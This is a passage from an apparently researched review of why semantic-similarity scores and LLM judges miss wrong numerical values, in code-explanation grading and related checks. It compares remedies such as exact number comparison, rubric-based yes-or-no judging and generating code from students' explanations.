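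*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) attributes the higher error rate for search queries at a threshold of 0.80 to their short, keyword-heavy wording, which makes them easier to confuse. If the error rates are shares of all queries, about 40% of the reused answers to search queries were wrong at 0.80 and about 13% at 0.99. These rates include all kinds of errors, so they don't show how often differing numbers were the cause.

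### Headlines that differ in their dates

The thesis *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* compares a small embedding model's similarity scores with human ratings of 1,500 sentence pairs from the SemEval data. It concludes that sentences differing only in their dates generally have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 1. This range is a rule of thumb drawn from reading examples, and the thesis doesn't count such pairs.

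The model gave a similarity score of 0.97 to the headline "The Note's Must-Reads for Friday, December 6, 2013" and the same headline for July 12, 2013, a pair that people rated 0.36 out of 1. It gave 0.89 to "10 Things to Know for Wednesday" and the Thursday version, which people rated 0.40. But it gave only 0.68 to "A dog jogs through the grass" and "A dog trots through the grass", which people rated as fully equivalent. Any cutoff low enough to accept the two sentences about the dog would also accept both pairs of headlines.

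These are some of the model's worst errors, selected for discussion in the thesis. The model's scores had an overall correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings, so this is another case in which a high correlation hides errors of this kind.

The errors may do little harm to the thesis's purpose, which is to find posts that repeat a false story. It uses a cutoff of 0.45 for the claim that the 2020 US election was stolen, for example, and a post that repeats this claim with a different date is probably still worth finding. A cutoff that works well for collecting related texts can therefore be unsuitable for checking facts.

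### A judge whose findings didn't affect the result

A deployed check can still miss wrong numbers when an LLM judge replaces cosine similarity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, audited the judge in a system that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers identified 30 recurring problems, including invented prices and totals and items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, but the system's automatic pass-or-fail check marked none of the conversations as failures.

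The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. But the judge could score only the system's understanding of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalization, and it recorded 113 of the 114 problems under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

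A deployed judge can thus detect an error and even lower a score without changing the decision. This explains less about wrong numbers than about the other defects, since only 9 of the 114 notes concerned the contents of the cart and the other 105 concerned confirmation. The audit rates the judge's ability to catch invented prices as low because the judge didn't compare the quoted price with the system's own record of the cart.

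## Tests of remedies for grading technical explanations

Developers can stop a grader from accepting 5 in place of 15 by changing how a model computes the similarity score, comparing the numbers separately, asking an LLM judge a narrower question, or turning the student's explanation into code and running it.

### Adding word overlap to the score

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, but it does fall when a number changes. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, therefore tried three ways of combining it with COMET, the translation metric that Amrhein and Sennrich had found to be not sensitive enough to wrong numbers. The first takes a weighted average of COMET and two overlap scores, BLEU and chrF. The second feeds the overlap scores into COMET as extra inputs. The third aligns the translation with the reference and tags each token OK or BAD, which should mark a wrong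 number directly. For comparison, they trained another version of COMET on translations with altered numbers and names.

The table gives the share of DEMETR pairs in which each version scored the better translation higher. The last column is a weighted score on the ACES collection, where higher is better.

| Version | All DEMETR errors | Critical errors | ACES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET alone | 93.7% | 95.8% | 9.8 |
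| Weighted average | 95.1% | 96.9% | 9.8 |
| Overlap scores as inputs | 95.6% | 97.0% | 7.9 |
| OK and BAD tags | 96.2% | 96.5% | 10.3 |
| Altered training examples | 93.7% | 95.5% | 11.7 |

The gains on critical errors, which include wrong numbers, were about one percentage point. Using overlap scores as inputs also made COMET worse on ACES. For translations that were too specific, BLEU scored the wrong version higher about 92% of the time, so a metric that relies on BLEU can make the same error.

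These figures measure ranking, not the size of the penalty, and Glushkova and colleagues don't report results for numbers separately. The tags would probably work less well on students' explanations, which differ from the expert's in many harmless ways. If the expert writes "named" and the student writes "entitled", "entitled" gets the same BAD tag as the 5.

### Three repairs on separately written texts

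Frias tried to repair the drift guard that had approved all 56 changed instructions. The first repair replaced its embedding model with the one that had performed best in the audit. The second used word overlap along with the cosine, to account for the high cosine that shared wording produces. The third used an inference model, which takes two texts together as input and predicts whether one follows from the other.

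| Repair | First corpus | Separately written corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine and word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The figures for the inference model are AUROCs. Frias doesn't name the measure for the other two rows, but chance performance is 0.5 for both AUROC and balanced accuracy, the measures used in the rest of the audit.

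Before running the test, Frias predicted that the better embedding model would fail and that the overlap method would reach at least 0.70 on the second corpus. The prediction about overlap was wrong, apparently because wording and meaning were related differently in the two corpora. In the first corpus, faithful rewrites had a word overlap of 0.11 to 0.50 with the original, while changed instructions averaged about 0.65. In the second, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap was a much less reliable clue to whether the meaning had changed.

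The second corpus has only 30 changed instructions and 10 faithful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the inference model's 0.533 is 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the test shows that a team could score 0.75 or 0.83 on its own examples and then do little better than chance on someone else's. Frias recommends testing any such check on texts by other authors, including pairs that differ only in a quantity.

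### The distance-to-distance ratio

Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, propose replacing the cosine with a measure of how a language model changes the distance between two texts. Let $x_i$ and $x'_i$ be the vectors of the tokens at position $i$ before the model takes context into account, and $y_i$ and $y'_i$ the vectors afterwards. The ratio is

$$\text{DDR}=\frac{\max_i d(x_i,x'_i)}{\max_i d(y_i,y'_i)},\qquad d(u,v)=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

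Suppose two texts differ in one token, and the starting vectors of the two versions have a cosine of 0.2, which is a distance of 1.26. If the largest distance after processing is 0.63, the ratio is 2. A high ratio means that context has brought the texts closer, which the method treats as a sign of similar meaning.

Qureshi and colleagues tested this on 500 excerpts from two books, replacing one to three words with either synonyms or random words. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" or "than relations". When one word was replaced, the correlation between an excerpt's synonym score and its random-word score was 0.94 for the cosine of averaged embeddings and 0.47 for the new ratio. They take the lower correlation as a sign that the ratio better distinguishes synonyms from random words. Random noise would also lower the correlation, but they also found that the ratio separated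 the two sets of scores more clearly.

The test doesn't show that the ratio would detect a wrong value. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that random words push a text away from the patterns of coherent language, and a wrong number usually wouldn't. "Than relations" is ungrammatical, while "with initial value 5" is a normal phrase. The method also requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, which rules out most pairs of student and expert explanations. For two identical texts, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

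### Training embeddings to separate values

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained a small embedding model, FOF-80M, on 66,610 examples of a kind mostly missing from ordinary contrastive training. For each example, a language model wrote two versions of a text, one faithful but wordier and the other a near-copy with one fact changed, sometimes a number. FOF-80M had to place the faithful version closer to the original.

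The model ranked the faithful version first in 0.42% of the test cases before this training and in 29.37% afterwards. The average cosine similarity of the faithful versions rose from 0.827 to 0.982, while that of the altered copies fell from 0.992 to 0.950.

The averages are now in the right order, but the model still gets most individual cases wrong. This is possible only if the faithful version leads by more than 0.11 on average in the cases the model gets right. Training evidently made the model respond strongly to some alterations but too weakly to most. Adeola doesn't report which kinds of alteration fall into each group, so the figure for altered numbers could be higher or lower than 29%.

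The test is harsher than ordinary grading in one respect, because the faithful versions averaged 574 words and the originals 116. But the training also made the model penalise omissions. The cosine between a football summary and its source article fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 after it, although experts had rated the summary fully consistent with the article. A model that grades this way would give low scores to correct but brief answers.

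In *TabEmbed*, Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a much larger improvement on table rows written as sentences, such as "The price is 40." The model had to find rows that met a condition, such as a price below 50.25. For hard negatives, they chose rows that looked similar to the query but broke the condition. A filter based on similarity alone might have discarded these rows as possible correct matches, but a program can check the condition exactly.

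For the smallest model, the quality of the top ten results rose from 30.6 to 65.6 out of 100. Numbers remained the hardest part. Purely numerical queries scored 46.4, while queries about categories scored 84.6. These sentences all follow a fixed pattern, which students' explanations don't. The method of making training examples would carry over more easily, because a program can also verify that `int num = 15;` contradicts an explanation that gives the value as 5.

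Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, changed a search model that, like BERTScore, matches each token with its closest counterpart. Their model gives important numbers in the query more weight. In the earlier ten-token example for BERTScore, giving the wrong number five times the weight of another token lowers the score only from 0.99 to

$$\frac{9\times1+5\times0.9}{9+5}\approx0.96$$

The extra weight does little while the model scores 15 and 5 as a close match. If training also lowered that score from 0.9 to 0.3, the result would be 0.75. Fujimaki and Kato therefore added a training objective for numbers and units. On financial searches, the full model scored 0.592 out of 1, compared with 0.545 without the extra weighting and 0.522 without the main numerical objective. A model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.50. On medical searches, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

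Some of the improvement may have come from recognising units, because the version of the objective that used only units did as well as the versions that used values. Recognising units would not help detect the error when a student writes 5 instead of 15. Training on financial texts alone also made general search worse. A score for how high the first relevant result appeared was 0.268, compared with 0.376 for the standard model. Adding ordinary searches to the training raised the score to 0.356 and barely affected the financial results.

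### Comparing the values with a program

Deng and colleagues conclude from their tests of embeddings that future models should perhaps not treat numbers like words. A grader can apply the same idea without retraining anything, by extracting the numbers and comparing them exactly. A simple version works as follows:

1. List the numbers in the code, $K$.
2. List the numbers in the reference answer, $R$. If one of them isn't in $K$, ask a person to check the reference.
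3. List the numbers in the student's answer, $A$.
4. Report a mismatch if $A$ contains a number that isn't in $K$, or lacks one that is in $R$.
5. If there is a mismatch, limit the grade to a fixed cap $c$. Otherwise, keep the similarity score $s$.

In symbols, the grade is

$$g=\begin{cases}\min(s,c) & \text{if } A\not\subseteq K \text{ or } R\not\subseteq A\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the explanation with the wrong value of num, $K$ and $R$ are both $\{15\}$, and $A$ is $\{5\}$. The number 5 isn't in the code, so it counts as a mismatch. A cap of 0.4 lowers GPT-4's score from 0.8 to 0.4. A student who writes 15 keeps the full score. The cap also works for long explanations, where the error would have less effect on a similarity score.

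The cap can only lower a grade. It can't help a student whose correct answer got a low similarity rating, as happened with `int divisor = 2;`. It also makes errors of its own if the program simply searches each text for digits:

| Code | Student's answer | Numbers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int num = 15;` | "sets num to fifteen" | 15 and none | False alarm |
| `int mask = 0x0F;` | "sets mask to 15" | 0 and 15 | False alarm |
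| `x = list[0];` | "gets the first element" | 0 and none | False alarm |
| `while (i < 10)` | "repeats while i is at most 9" | 10 and 9 | False alarm if i is a whole number |
| `int low = 5; int high = 15;` | "low starts at 15 and high at 5" | 5, 15 and 15, 5 | Missed error |
| `if (x > 10)` | "checks that x is at least 10" | 10 and 10 | Missed error |

In the table, the reference is assumed to contain the same numbers as the code. In the second row, `0x0F` is 15 in hexadecimal (base 16), but a search for the digits 0 to 9 finds only zeros.

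Some of these errors are easy to fix. A compiler can read `0x0F` correctly, and a short list can convert number words. But the list may also convert the "one" in "one of the variables" to 1. Converting "first element" to 0 is right for Java but wrong for languages whose indexes start at 1. "At most 9" means the same as "less than 10" only for whole numbers, so the program also needs the variable's type.

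To catch the two missed errors, the program has to record each number and what it does, for instance that 15 is the initial value of num. It can find a number's role in the code by parsing, but finding it in a student's sentence usually takes a language model, which may be as inconsistent as Gemma was when it listed facts for Aksoy and colleagues.

Some correct numbers don't appear in the code. In the program with an array of eleven integers, a student could rightly say that the loop runs 10 times, and the checker would flag the number if the code doesn't contain a 10. It could also accept the false claim that the array has 5 values if 5 is one of its elements. A teacher would have to list values like the loop count in advance, or the grader would have to run the program.

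Search systems provide some evidence that checking numbers separately can work. DeepQuant extracts quantities with a dedicated tool, scores them separately from the words and combines the two scores. Fujimaki and Kato report that it matched their own model on financial searches, at 0.59, and scored lower on medical ones, at 0.44. They add that DeepQuant's creators regard the extraction tool as a single point of failure. This is a good reason to have a teacher or an LLM judge review a mismatch before it lowers a student's grade.

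### Asking a yes-or-no question about each value

An LLM judge can understand "fifteen" and "first element" without special rules. Its main weakness in the similarity tests, even with a chain-of-thought prompt, was deciding how much a wrong value should cost. The teacher can take that decision away from the judge by writing a rubric with a separate item for each required fact. For `int num = 15;`, the judge would see the code and answer two questions:

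- Does the explanation say that the line creates or sets up num?
- Does it give the initial value as 15, in any notation?

A program then calculates the grade. If the second item is worth half the marks, the student who wrote 5 gets 0.5, and if it is compulsory, the student fails. Either way, everyone who makes this mistake loses the same amount if the judge answers the question correctly.

*SoK* (2026), on grading written legal answers, proposes a similar division of work. The judge assesses yes-or-no criteria and supports its verdicts with quotations, while ordinary code checks the quotations and adds up the points. If a quotation fails the check, the system records a technical error instead of deducting marks. The proposal also sets rules in advance for work that follows from an earlier mistake, since such work caused many of the disagreements over partial credit in *RealMath-Eval*. For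 the wrong value of num, the judge would have to quote "with initial value 5", so a teacher could see at once why the student lost marks.

Some evidence suggests that simple verdicts are more reliable. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) found that when Qwen 2.5-72B graded short science answers, it agreed strongly with experts on two-way verdicts but less on finer rubrics. Some of this gap is expected, because graders have fewer ways to disagree when there are only two grades.

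*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) measured accuracy on individual rubric items. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 89% of items in one course and over 99% in another. Most errors came from misreading handwriting, which isn't a problem with typed explanations. But GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected a vector with all its signs reversed, even though the rubric explicitly allowed it. A judge could also reject "fifteen" or "at most 9" when the rubric allows any notation.

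Small error rates also add up. If a judge is right on 95% of items and its errors are independent, it gets all five items in a five-item rubric right only 77% of the time ($0.95^5\approx0.77$). A short rubric that covers only the important values is therefore safer than one that lists every detail.

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested rubric-based grading on a larger scale. Two people had independently graded the code that 570 students wrote for a computer vision exam. The LLM graders received the question, a rubric and a reference solution. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison slightly favours the model, because averaging two marks removes some of the human error. In a fairer test that treated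 the model as a third grader, it still did better than a human.

Removing the reference solution changed a cheaper Gemini model's average marking error from 1.8 points too low to 3.3 points too high. This fits the FBI results, in which a reference answer helped GPT-4-Turbo catch wrong numbers.

Habibullah and colleagues tested a remedy for lenient grading, a short instruction to be strict that included "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." It made 14 of 17 open models far less accurate, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points. On a second exam, the same instruction helped seven of the open models, because they had been marking too generously.

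In two of the runs, the explanations for 20% and 43% of the zero scores listed partial credit. This is the opposite of GPT-4's mistake with num, because these models identified correct work but gave it no marks. A rule about one required value is less likely to have such wide effects than a general instruction to be harsh. Calculating the total in code would prevent this contradiction between explanation and score.

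Habibullah and colleagues also fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers. The models then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human would, and the strict instruction had almost no effect on them. These results are for marks on whole programming tasks, so they don't show how often a judge with a rubric would accept a wrong value in an explanation.

### Turning the explanation into code

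Some programming courses use "Explain in Plain English" questions, which ask students what a piece of code does. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* describes an early automatic grader that used a simple statistical model based on which words an answer contained. It graded about as well as a typical human. But *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) points out that the grader needed a large set of human-graded answers for every new question. A grader that ignores word order also can't detect that two values have swapped places.

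In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) gave GPT-4 a student's explanation and asked it to write the function it described. A program then ran the function on a set of test inputs, and the student passed only if every output was right.

Testing code generated from a student's explanation avoids most of the value checker's problems with notation. Code generated from "fifteen" and code with `0x0F` both produce 15, and "at most 9" behaves like "less than 10" for whole numbers. If a student swaps the values of low and high, the generated code swaps them too, and a suitable test will fail.

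Smith and Zilles compared the method's grades with human grades for 6,380 exam answers to 42 questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.58. Generating five versions and taking a majority vote gave the same result, and accepting an answer if any of the five passed gave 0.57. Kappa was above 0.8 for some longer functions but 0.4 or lower for several very short ones.

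Most disagreements occurred when the tests passed an answer that the human graders had failed. The course required students to describe the purpose of the code, so "the sum divided by the length" was not an acceptable description of an average. Many of these disagreements would disappear for explanations of single lines, where such literal answers are usually fine. The kappa of 0.58 therefore probably understates how well the method judges factual correctness. It also dates from 2023, and newer models write better code.

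The method also marked some correct answers wrong. One function returned the text between two markers, which were stored in the variables y and z. When a student wrote "between y and z", GPT-4 generated code that looked for the letters themselves. Smith and Zilles suggest giving the model more context. That context shouldn't include the original line, because the model could then copy the 15 and hide the student's mistake.

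Two of the paper's examples may contain wrong values that nobody noticed. The printed function returns true when the remainder after dividing x by 2 is 0. The paper presents two student answers as correct but too literal, yet both give the remainder as 1. As written, they describe a test for odd numbers, which should give the wrong result for every whole number. This may be only a misprint, but it shows how easily a reader can overlook one digit.

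Running the code catches a wrong value only if the value changes something the tests check. The program with num finds the smallest divisor greater than 1. The answer is 3 for 15 but 5 for the student's value of 5, so a test of the output would catch the error. But a student who wrote 9 would pass, because the smallest divisor of 9 is also 3. A test that inspects num right after the line runs would catch both mistakes.

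Tests of thresholds also need carefully chosen inputs. If the code checks `x > 10` and the student writes "greater than 12", inputs of 5 and 20 give the same result for both. Among whole numbers, only 11 and 12 give different results. To detect the error in "at least 10", the tests must include exactly 10. The teacher decides which details matter by choosing the inputs. Smith and Zilles give the example of a function that returns −1 when it can't find a value. A test with a missing value forces students to describe that case.

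The explanation also has to contain enough information to generate the code. "Initialize num to some number" doesn't specify a value, so the model has to invent one. The student fails if it chooses 0 but passes if it happens to choose 15, the correct value. The remark that `int divisor = 2;` stores the smallest divisor describes the variable's purpose well but doesn't give its starting value. For explanations like these, a failed test can mean that the student left something out rather than misunderstood the code.
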